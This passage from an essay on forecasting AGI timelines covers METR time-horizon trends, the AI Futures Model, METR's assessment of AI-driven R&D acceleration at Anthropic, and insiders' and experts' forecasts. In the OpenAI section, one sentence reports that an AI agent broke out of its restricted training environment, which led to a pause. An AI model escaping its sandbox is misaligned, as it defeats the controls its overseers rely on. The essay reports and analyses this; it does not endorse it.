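A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months.

| Required horizon at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
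|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | Around the start of 2030 | September 2032 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | July 2030 | September 2033 |

Seven months was the average doubling time from 2019 to early 2025, and four months is closer to the recent pace.

Small measurement errors hardly affect these dates. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake, which lowered some recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That would move a forecast by little more than a month at the faster pace. But METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its data can't show whether the trend continues to horizons anywhere near a work-year.

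The kind of task makes more difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and a third to a half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies as on METR's. If the same ratios hold at 80% success, the horizon on easy-to-check tasks would reach a work-year about 17 months earlier than the table shows, and the horizon on typical company tasks would reach it four to six months later.

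### The threshold works like a definition

Nobody has measured what horizon a coding AI would need before a company preferred it to its engineers, so anyone who picks a number is deciding what AC means in practice. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three work-years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On the four-month doubling trend, that change alone moves the forecast date for AC about six months earlier, even if AI improves no faster.

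Lifland and colleagues have conceded that AC may not correspond to any finite horizon. An AI might complete three-year programming tasks with clear instructions and still be unable to work out what a company's users need. If AC required an infinite horizon, a steady doubling trend would never reach it.

A trend that speeds up could. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about 25 months, in June 2028, instead of 37. All the later doublings together take a finite time:

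4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, so it passes every threshold, however high, before then. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 better than this general kind of curve did, but those data can't rule out a later acceleration.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress many times, with different guesses about the uncertain quantities. In each simulation, AI gradually takes over coding, which lets researchers run more experiments. AI also gets better at "research taste", or choosing which experiments are worth running. Faster research increases effective compute, which further improves AI's coding and research taste. The simulation continues through Automated Coder (AC) and Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and beyond.

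The authors' median dates for AC have moved earlier with each update.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The first version, from December 2025, gave later dates than the group's earlier work, mainly because its members had come to expect less help from AI before it could do all the coding.

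The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April. METR had published revised horizons that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more popular and useful. The medians for TED-AI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

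In August the group added two other ways to date AC, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift because it's easier to guess the uplift at which AC arrives than the time horizon. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC:

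months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028, but estimates of the starting uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 puts AC in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

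Staff surveys are weak evidence for such an important number. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The trend across such surveys may be more informative than the estimates themselves, if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time.

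Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs to all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices. He then moved his forecast one month earlier because of how well events were tracking *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a preliminary estimate that progress was running at about 75% of that scenario's pace.

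The forecasters shared a model but still disagreed widely in August. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that AC would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same confidence was October 2070. Lifland had delayed his forecast to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The group also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this and others hadn't thought much about it, so part of the shift since April may come from the clarification.

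### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, mainly concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic from the inside, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

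Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's calculations, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

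Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but the internal models make that reading hard to defend.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore didn't have a SAR in October. Any forecast of SAR in 2027 implies a large change within 14 months.

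Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's researchers saw that evidence, so their guess is better informed than an outsider's, but they report that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

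### From twice as fast to SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives almost the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9 above normal, and AI accounts for 80% of that:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November. He was then the most bullish of the authors, and gave SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, they all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

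They estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
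| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates agree more closely than independent estimates would, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company. Davidson's model also assumes that software improvements can keep AI progress accelerating without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

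The February date comes from discarding most of the model's simulations. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the remaining simulations.

Discarding simulations treats 1.7 as a known fact, but METR's estimate could be wrong. Suppose there was a 60% chance that METR would report a doubling if AI really was speeding up progress by at least 1.7, and a 10% chance that it would do so otherwise. Someone who began with 4% should then raise their probability to

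(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Someone who started at 20% should move to 60%. The percentages for METR's report are invented, but they show why people could reach very different conclusions from the same report. METR's findings didn't surprise Mowshowitz, and he changed his view only a little, because he had already taken the companies' descriptions of their progress seriously. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

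Forecasting TED-AI also requires estimating how soon it would follow SAR. Suppose one author gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Any TED-AI would also count as a SAR, so this author gives TED-AI about a 71% chance (0.5 / 0.7) of arriving before 2028 if SAR does. If SAR came in September 2027, TED-AI would have only about four months to follow.

### How much faster are the researchers?

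If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the extra progress. With s as the share of past progress that came from software, doubling the total pace requires software to improve

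1 + 1 / s

times as fast as before. This is 3 times if software provided half of past progress, and 2.5 times if it provided two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

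If experiment compute doesn't grow faster than before, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times as much. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams waste time on coordination.

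Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits. Cotra says that if the uplift keeps growing along with AI's abilities, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The estimate of ten depends heavily on how much computing power the researchers had for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments use a separate supply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to expand that supply once AI made its researchers faster. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

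speed of software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × experiment compute⁰·⁴⁵

AI would have to multiply labour by 7.4 to triple the speed of software progress with no extra computing power, but by only 3 if experiment compute also tripled. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. With a share of 50%, the AI-driven speed-up is at most 1.45 (1 + 0.5 × 0.9), which is much closer to what forecasters had expected before November.

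Extra code is also a poor measure of extra research, because people will write code for weak ideas when it takes almost no effort. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, analysed what Anthropic's increased code output implies about research speed. A commenter on Kwa's post described using AI to test many more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

### Will it keep accelerating?

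*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

When AI does AI research, progress accelerates if each improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next improvement harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research labour, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If research speed depends only on labour, the next doubling takes 75% as long as the last (1.5 / 2), and progress accelerates. If research speed depends equally on labour and experiment compute, and compute doesn't grow, doubling labour makes research only √2 times as fast. The next doubling then takes about 106% as long as the last (1.5 / √2), and progress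 slows down.

The second case is too pessimistic in one way, because companies add computing power every year. AI researchers may also design experiments that need less of it. But chips are likely to be scarce by the end of the decade, so the loop could be strong for a while and then weaken. The weakening may come too late to affect the AI Futures forecast of SAR in 2027.

Some steps also take time however clever the researchers are. A new training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it, and the authors added this delay to their model in August. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also imposed a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI to allow for unforeseen delays.

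Small differences in the rate of acceleration have a large effect on the date. The next table shows when SAR would arrive if it required four or eight more years of progress at the old pace, counting from November 2026. When the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every d years, the progress after t years is

2 × d × (2^(t/d) − 1) / ln 2

| Pace of progress | Four old-pace years needed | Eight old-pace years needed |
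|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the old pace, with no further change | September 2029 | July 2032 |
| Twice the old pace, with no further change | November 2028 | November 2030 |
| Twice the old pace, doubling every year | February 2028 | October 2028 |
| Twice the old pace, doubling every six months | October 2027 | March 2028 |

Without further acceleration, doubling the distance to SAR adds two or three years, so forecasters need to know how far away it is. With fast acceleration, doubling the distance adds only five months. This is why people who believe in a strong loop can be confident of an early date without knowing exactly what a SAR requires, and why the same METR report means much less to people who doubt the loop.

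Mowshowitz makes a similar point about small changes in acceleration. In mid-November, he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In December 2025, Patel had argued that AI might need a bigger breakthrough to learn on the job.

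### Tasks without a score

The AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only tasks with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. In its work on time horizons, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

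AI research includes both kinds of work. It is easy to measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, and a company can let AI try thousands of variations. Decisions about which line of research deserves a month of scarce computing power are much harder to score, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. A SAR must also make these decisions well, so benchmark progress may overstate how close AI is to replacing the best researchers.

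The problem is worse for TED-AI, which also has to beat the best negotiators, editors and strategists, whose results may take years to judge. A SAR might find a way to train AI on such work, as AI Futures predicts. But if AI needed years of real cases to learn from, it could take over AI research in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer in 2030.

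## What do people inside AI companies and safety organisations expect?

Most leaders of the big AI companies expect AGI within about three years or think it is already here. Their dates are close to the AI Futures Project's and decades earlier than the typical LEAP expert's. But they seldom give probabilities for their dates, and they don't all define AGI the same way.

### Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he saw a very good chance in April of AGI within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. Between June and October the near end of his window moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty. But with the extra year on either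 side, the June forecast ran from mid-2028 to mid-2032, so the October window falls within it. Kanchwala writes in *'It's Soon'* that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis said earlier in the year, and that some report longer windows.

In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis gives a demanding definition of AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He reasons that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

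Almost no physicist could pass that test, so it measures the best that a human mind can do. It would also be hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so an AI might fail because it had too little training data rather than too little intelligence. An AI that passed might still be bad at other kinds of work, such as running a meeting.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, avoids some of this trouble by splitting AGI into stages. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is close to the definition Legg helped write in the 2000s. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including what only exceptional people manage, such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. Superintelligence goes far beyond that. In November 2026 Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and called the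 number provisional.

Legg's date looks about a year earlier than Hassabis's, but Hassabis's definition of AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI. The two could agree completely about the technology, and if they do, they expect AI to go from ordinary human ability to Einstein's in a year or two.

### Anthropic's "country of geniuses"

Anthropic made the boldest official forecast of any AI company. In March 2025, in a post about its advice to the White House, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI in an essay the year before:

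- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, from watching videos to ordering materials and directing experiments.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

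Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a strong form of cognitive AGI, since most definitions don't require millions of copies of the system.

It is less clear how confident Anthropic was. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares the company's statements. The post said "we expect" and credited the forecast to Amodei's essay, but the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The advice itself said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood interpreted these statements as a probability of about 50%. It knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon, Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark.

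Redwood then tried to turn the description into a test. It reasoned that powerful AI should be able to do three things with little or no human help: carry out AI research at least as fast as people would, do the remote scientific work of a company or laboratory in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast fails if it is obvious by the start of July 2027 that AI can do none of the three. This is generous to Anthropic, because success at AI research alone would prevent the forecast from failing.

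To test Anthropic's forecast before 2027, Redwood worked out what would have to happen in 2026 if the forecast was right. It did this by compressing the remaining events of the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of their original timespan.

| Date | What AI can do at the leading company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete a day's engineering work | 1.8 times |
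| June 2026 | Usually complete two weeks' work | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Usually complete many months' work | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Practically all research engineering | – |
| February 2027 | Practically all AI research | – |
| March 2027 | Everything in Amodei's description | – |

Redwood thought this very unlikely and gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. It expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's first row.

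As of December 2026, the "late 2026" part of Anthropic's forecast is almost over. METR found in October that Anthropic's AI still needed human help to contribute much to the most important parts of training, which is well short of what the December row describes. But progress has been faster than Redwood itself forecast. Redwood extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours in May. Redwood expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and they had reached that by October 2026. It also expected engineers to be working about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year. Anthropic's staff were already reporting a fourfold speed-up in April, though METR distrusts such surveys.

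Redwood had said in advance that if June 2026 matched the table, it would raise its estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%, with even odds by the start of 2031. Progress in 2026 fell between the table and Redwood's expectations. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods now give a date of July 2027 or later for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and Redwood thinks powerful AI would have to be more capable than that. Anthropic's predicted date is therefore probably too early, but if it is wrong by only a year or so, it will still be far more accurate than predictions of AGI in the 2040s.

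Kanchwala cites remarks at Davos in January 2025, when Amodei predicted that AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, so by January 2028 at the latest. Unlike his definition of powerful AI, this description doesn't require Nobel-level ability or millions of copies. It also doesn't exclude physical tasks, and if Amodei meant to include them, the state of household robots makes this date look much less likely than his date for powerful AI.

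### OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders have lately been more willing to say that AGI has arrived than to say when anything beyond it will. In September 2026, Greg Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The definition it had to meet was OpenAI's looser one, systems that are generally smarter than humans. That definition is too vague for anyone to check his claim, and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether they agreed.

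OpenAI's clearest target with a date is for automated AI research. In an autumn 2025 livestream covered by TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Sam Altman said that the company's models should work like research interns within a year and could be fully independent researchers by 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave March 2028 as the internal goal for fully independent researchers and warned that "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about such dates. A company can set a goal without thinking it has even odds of meeting it, so March 2028 isn't a median forecast. A fully independent AI researcher is also closer to the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher than to AGI.

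Altman's other forecast from that period has already come true. Fortune (2025) reported in September that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem surely counts, and it took one year rather than five. The forecast was easy to fulfil, though, since even a chess computer does things that we can't.

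More recent statements are about what comes after AGI. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they didn't say where the first limit should be. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), published two days later, reports that Altman described OpenAI's next class of models as the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Neither statement helps much with dating AGI. But according to the November post, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of its restricted training environment. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's, could therefore be too early even if no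 new law requires one.

### AI safety leaders

People who run organisations concerned with AI risk also expect AGI early. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of catastrophic risks, asked attendees for the year in which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer among the 59 people who agreed to publication was 2033. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody chose a year after 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

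The question defined AGI as AI that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". Its tests of cost and feasibility match those in the AI Impacts question on full automation of labour (FAOL). The definition includes physical jobs. One respondent pointed out that these make up far more than a tenth of all jobs, so AI confined to computers couldn't reach 90%. Another would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

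This survey's date of 2033 is the median of individual answers, but the published researcher dates of 2047 and 2116 come from combined curves. The table uses medians of individual answers throughout so that the surveys can be compared fairly. For the AI Impacts survey, those medians include only the researchers who supplied years.

| Who answered, and when | What AI has to be able to do | Median 50% year |
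|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Over 90% of roles | 2033 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2043 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2093 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Every desk occupation, in a product on sale, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |

Differences in definition and timing may be enough to explain the ten-year gap between the safety leaders' date and the HLMI date. HLMI requires "every task", a stricter standard than the safety leaders' 90% of roles, and the researchers answered more than two years before the safety leaders. The researchers' combined date for HLMI had already moved by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

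Wording could also explain a large part of the sixty-year gap with FAOL. FAOL covers "all occupations", so the researchers' estimates had to include the job they had just named as one of the hardest to automate. Someone answering the safety leaders' question could leave that job in the remaining 10%. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so we can't say how much of the gap this explains.

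LEAP provides a better check because its experts answered only two or three months after the safety leaders. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require robots, which should make the date earlier, but the system has to master every desk job and be on sale, and the panel has to agree that it qualifies. Wording could explain the whole 17-year difference only if the last few desk jobs and the panel's agreement took 17 years longer than automating the jobs of most cooks, builders and nurses. That's hard to believe, so the two groups must also disagree about AI.

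One obvious reason is selection, since people who think AGI is far away have less reason to spend their careers on its dangers. Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI by 2040 and are four times as likely as the rest to go into AI safety. Then 80% of the safety field would expect AGI by 2040, even if its members knew nothing that other researchers didn't. The summit's invitations narrowed the group further, to people from overlapping circles who read many of the same arguments. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 59 independent judgements would be.

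### Do insiders know something?

The best reason to listen to people at AI companies is that they see models before anyone else does. For example, the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. Insiders also know which training methods are working and how much computing power their companies have ordered.

Early access puts insiders only months ahead, but their forecasts differ from outsiders' by decades. Companies release most of their models within a year or so, and outsiders can then see what insiders saw. If early access were the main reason for insiders' short timelines, LEAP's experts should by the spring of 2026 have reached the dates that insiders gave in 2024, but their forecasts were still much later. Access may matter more in future if companies keep their best systems internal for longer, or if the crucial evidence is about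 how AI research is speeding up. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on that speed-up.

Seeing AI models early doesn't seem to make people good at predicting the next ones. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who has spent three years testing what AI can do, commented that recent progress had been "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that AI keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions.

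People who discount company leaders' forecasts usually point to the leaders' financial interests. Training runs cost billions, and investors are more likely to fund them if they expect AGI soon. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Sometimes the evidence for a forecast comes from a business in which the forecaster has a financial interest. 澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis's shorter forecast rests partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

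But the forecasts are probably not only marketing, because more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for the means to slow down. It states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and its signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. A chief executive might sign because warning about a product's power also advertises it, or because rules that hold back newcomers can help established companies, but those motives are unlikely to explain why so many employees signed. Most of the staff are probably sincere. They also chose to work at companies that are trying to build AGI, so they were more likely than other people to expect it soon, even before they saw any unreleased model.

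Safety leaders have less to gain from a company's share price, but early dates make their work look more urgent to donors and governments. LEAP's academics also have an incentive to predict later dates, because a professor who wrongly predicts AGI in 2028 will soon be embarrassed, while a prediction of 2050 won't be tested for decades. So we can't tell who is right from their motives. Todd's review of recent forecasts found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic and that most other people expected slower progress than occurred. That record is a better reason to take the leaders seriously than their access or sincerity.

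Vague wording is a bigger practical problem than bias, because readers can correct for a known bias. If an executive's dates are usually a year too early, a reader can add a year to Pachocki's March 2028 and know what to look for in March 2029. Adjusting the date doesn't help with "the AGI era", because the phrase doesn't specify what to look for.

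## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2033 or 2050. But the people who make such forecasts often also predict nearer-term results, such as test scores and revenue, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed.

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

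### Test scores

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. After joining LEAP in August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most forecasters expected. The best AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, almost reaching his 2030 figure more than three years early.

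LEAP's experts missed by even more on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. His own forecast had been 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

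The test had only 15 problems, though, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, according to a note under the Forecasting Research Institute's post. The higher figure may come from a score of eight out of 15, which is 53%. A model able to solve a third of such problems would score between 13% and 53% about 95% of the time, so luck could explain a good part of the miss.

METR's time horizon is a better test of the panel because all three groups forecast it in the same few weeks of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts from each group for software tasks at 80% success.

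| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already more than the public expected by December and close to what the other two groups expected.

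The experts' answer shows what they probably assumed. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 8.4 months left in the year means

months per doubling = 8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7

That matches the older trend. At the recent pace of about four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year, and Todd predicted 6. He blames his earlier misses on not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

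He also misread percentages. When a score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who assumes it will keep gaining two points every six months will expect the climb from 2% to 20% to take four and a half years, while one who assumes it will keep doubling will expect it to take less than two.

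Another group predicted test scores much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey from AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than LEAP's experts.

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
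| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath but too optimistic about SWE-bench. Their 40% for the end of 2025 was also higher than the 32% Todd later gave for the end of 2026. People who already expected AGI soon were fairly accurate about test scores, so it isn't quite true that almost everyone underestimated AI.

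### Problems nobody had solved

The AI Impacts surveys also contain inaccurate forecasts. In 2022, the researchers surveyed expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later, the forecast moved to 2025, although 80,000 Hours points out that AI could arguably do it already.

Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, 28 years before the December 2024 survey's approximate date of 2054 for a problem of that rank.

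Other groups' forecasts were closer but still much too late. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 thought AI was 60% likely to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was that AI would solve one without human help, and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal, by December 2035, though only 17 people answered. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

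Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. An event with a 7% chance happens about one time in 14, so this one result doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable. His reasoning is easier to fault, because he had expected AI to be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers, and in mathematics the difference turned out to be small.

### *AI 2027* and other bold forecasts

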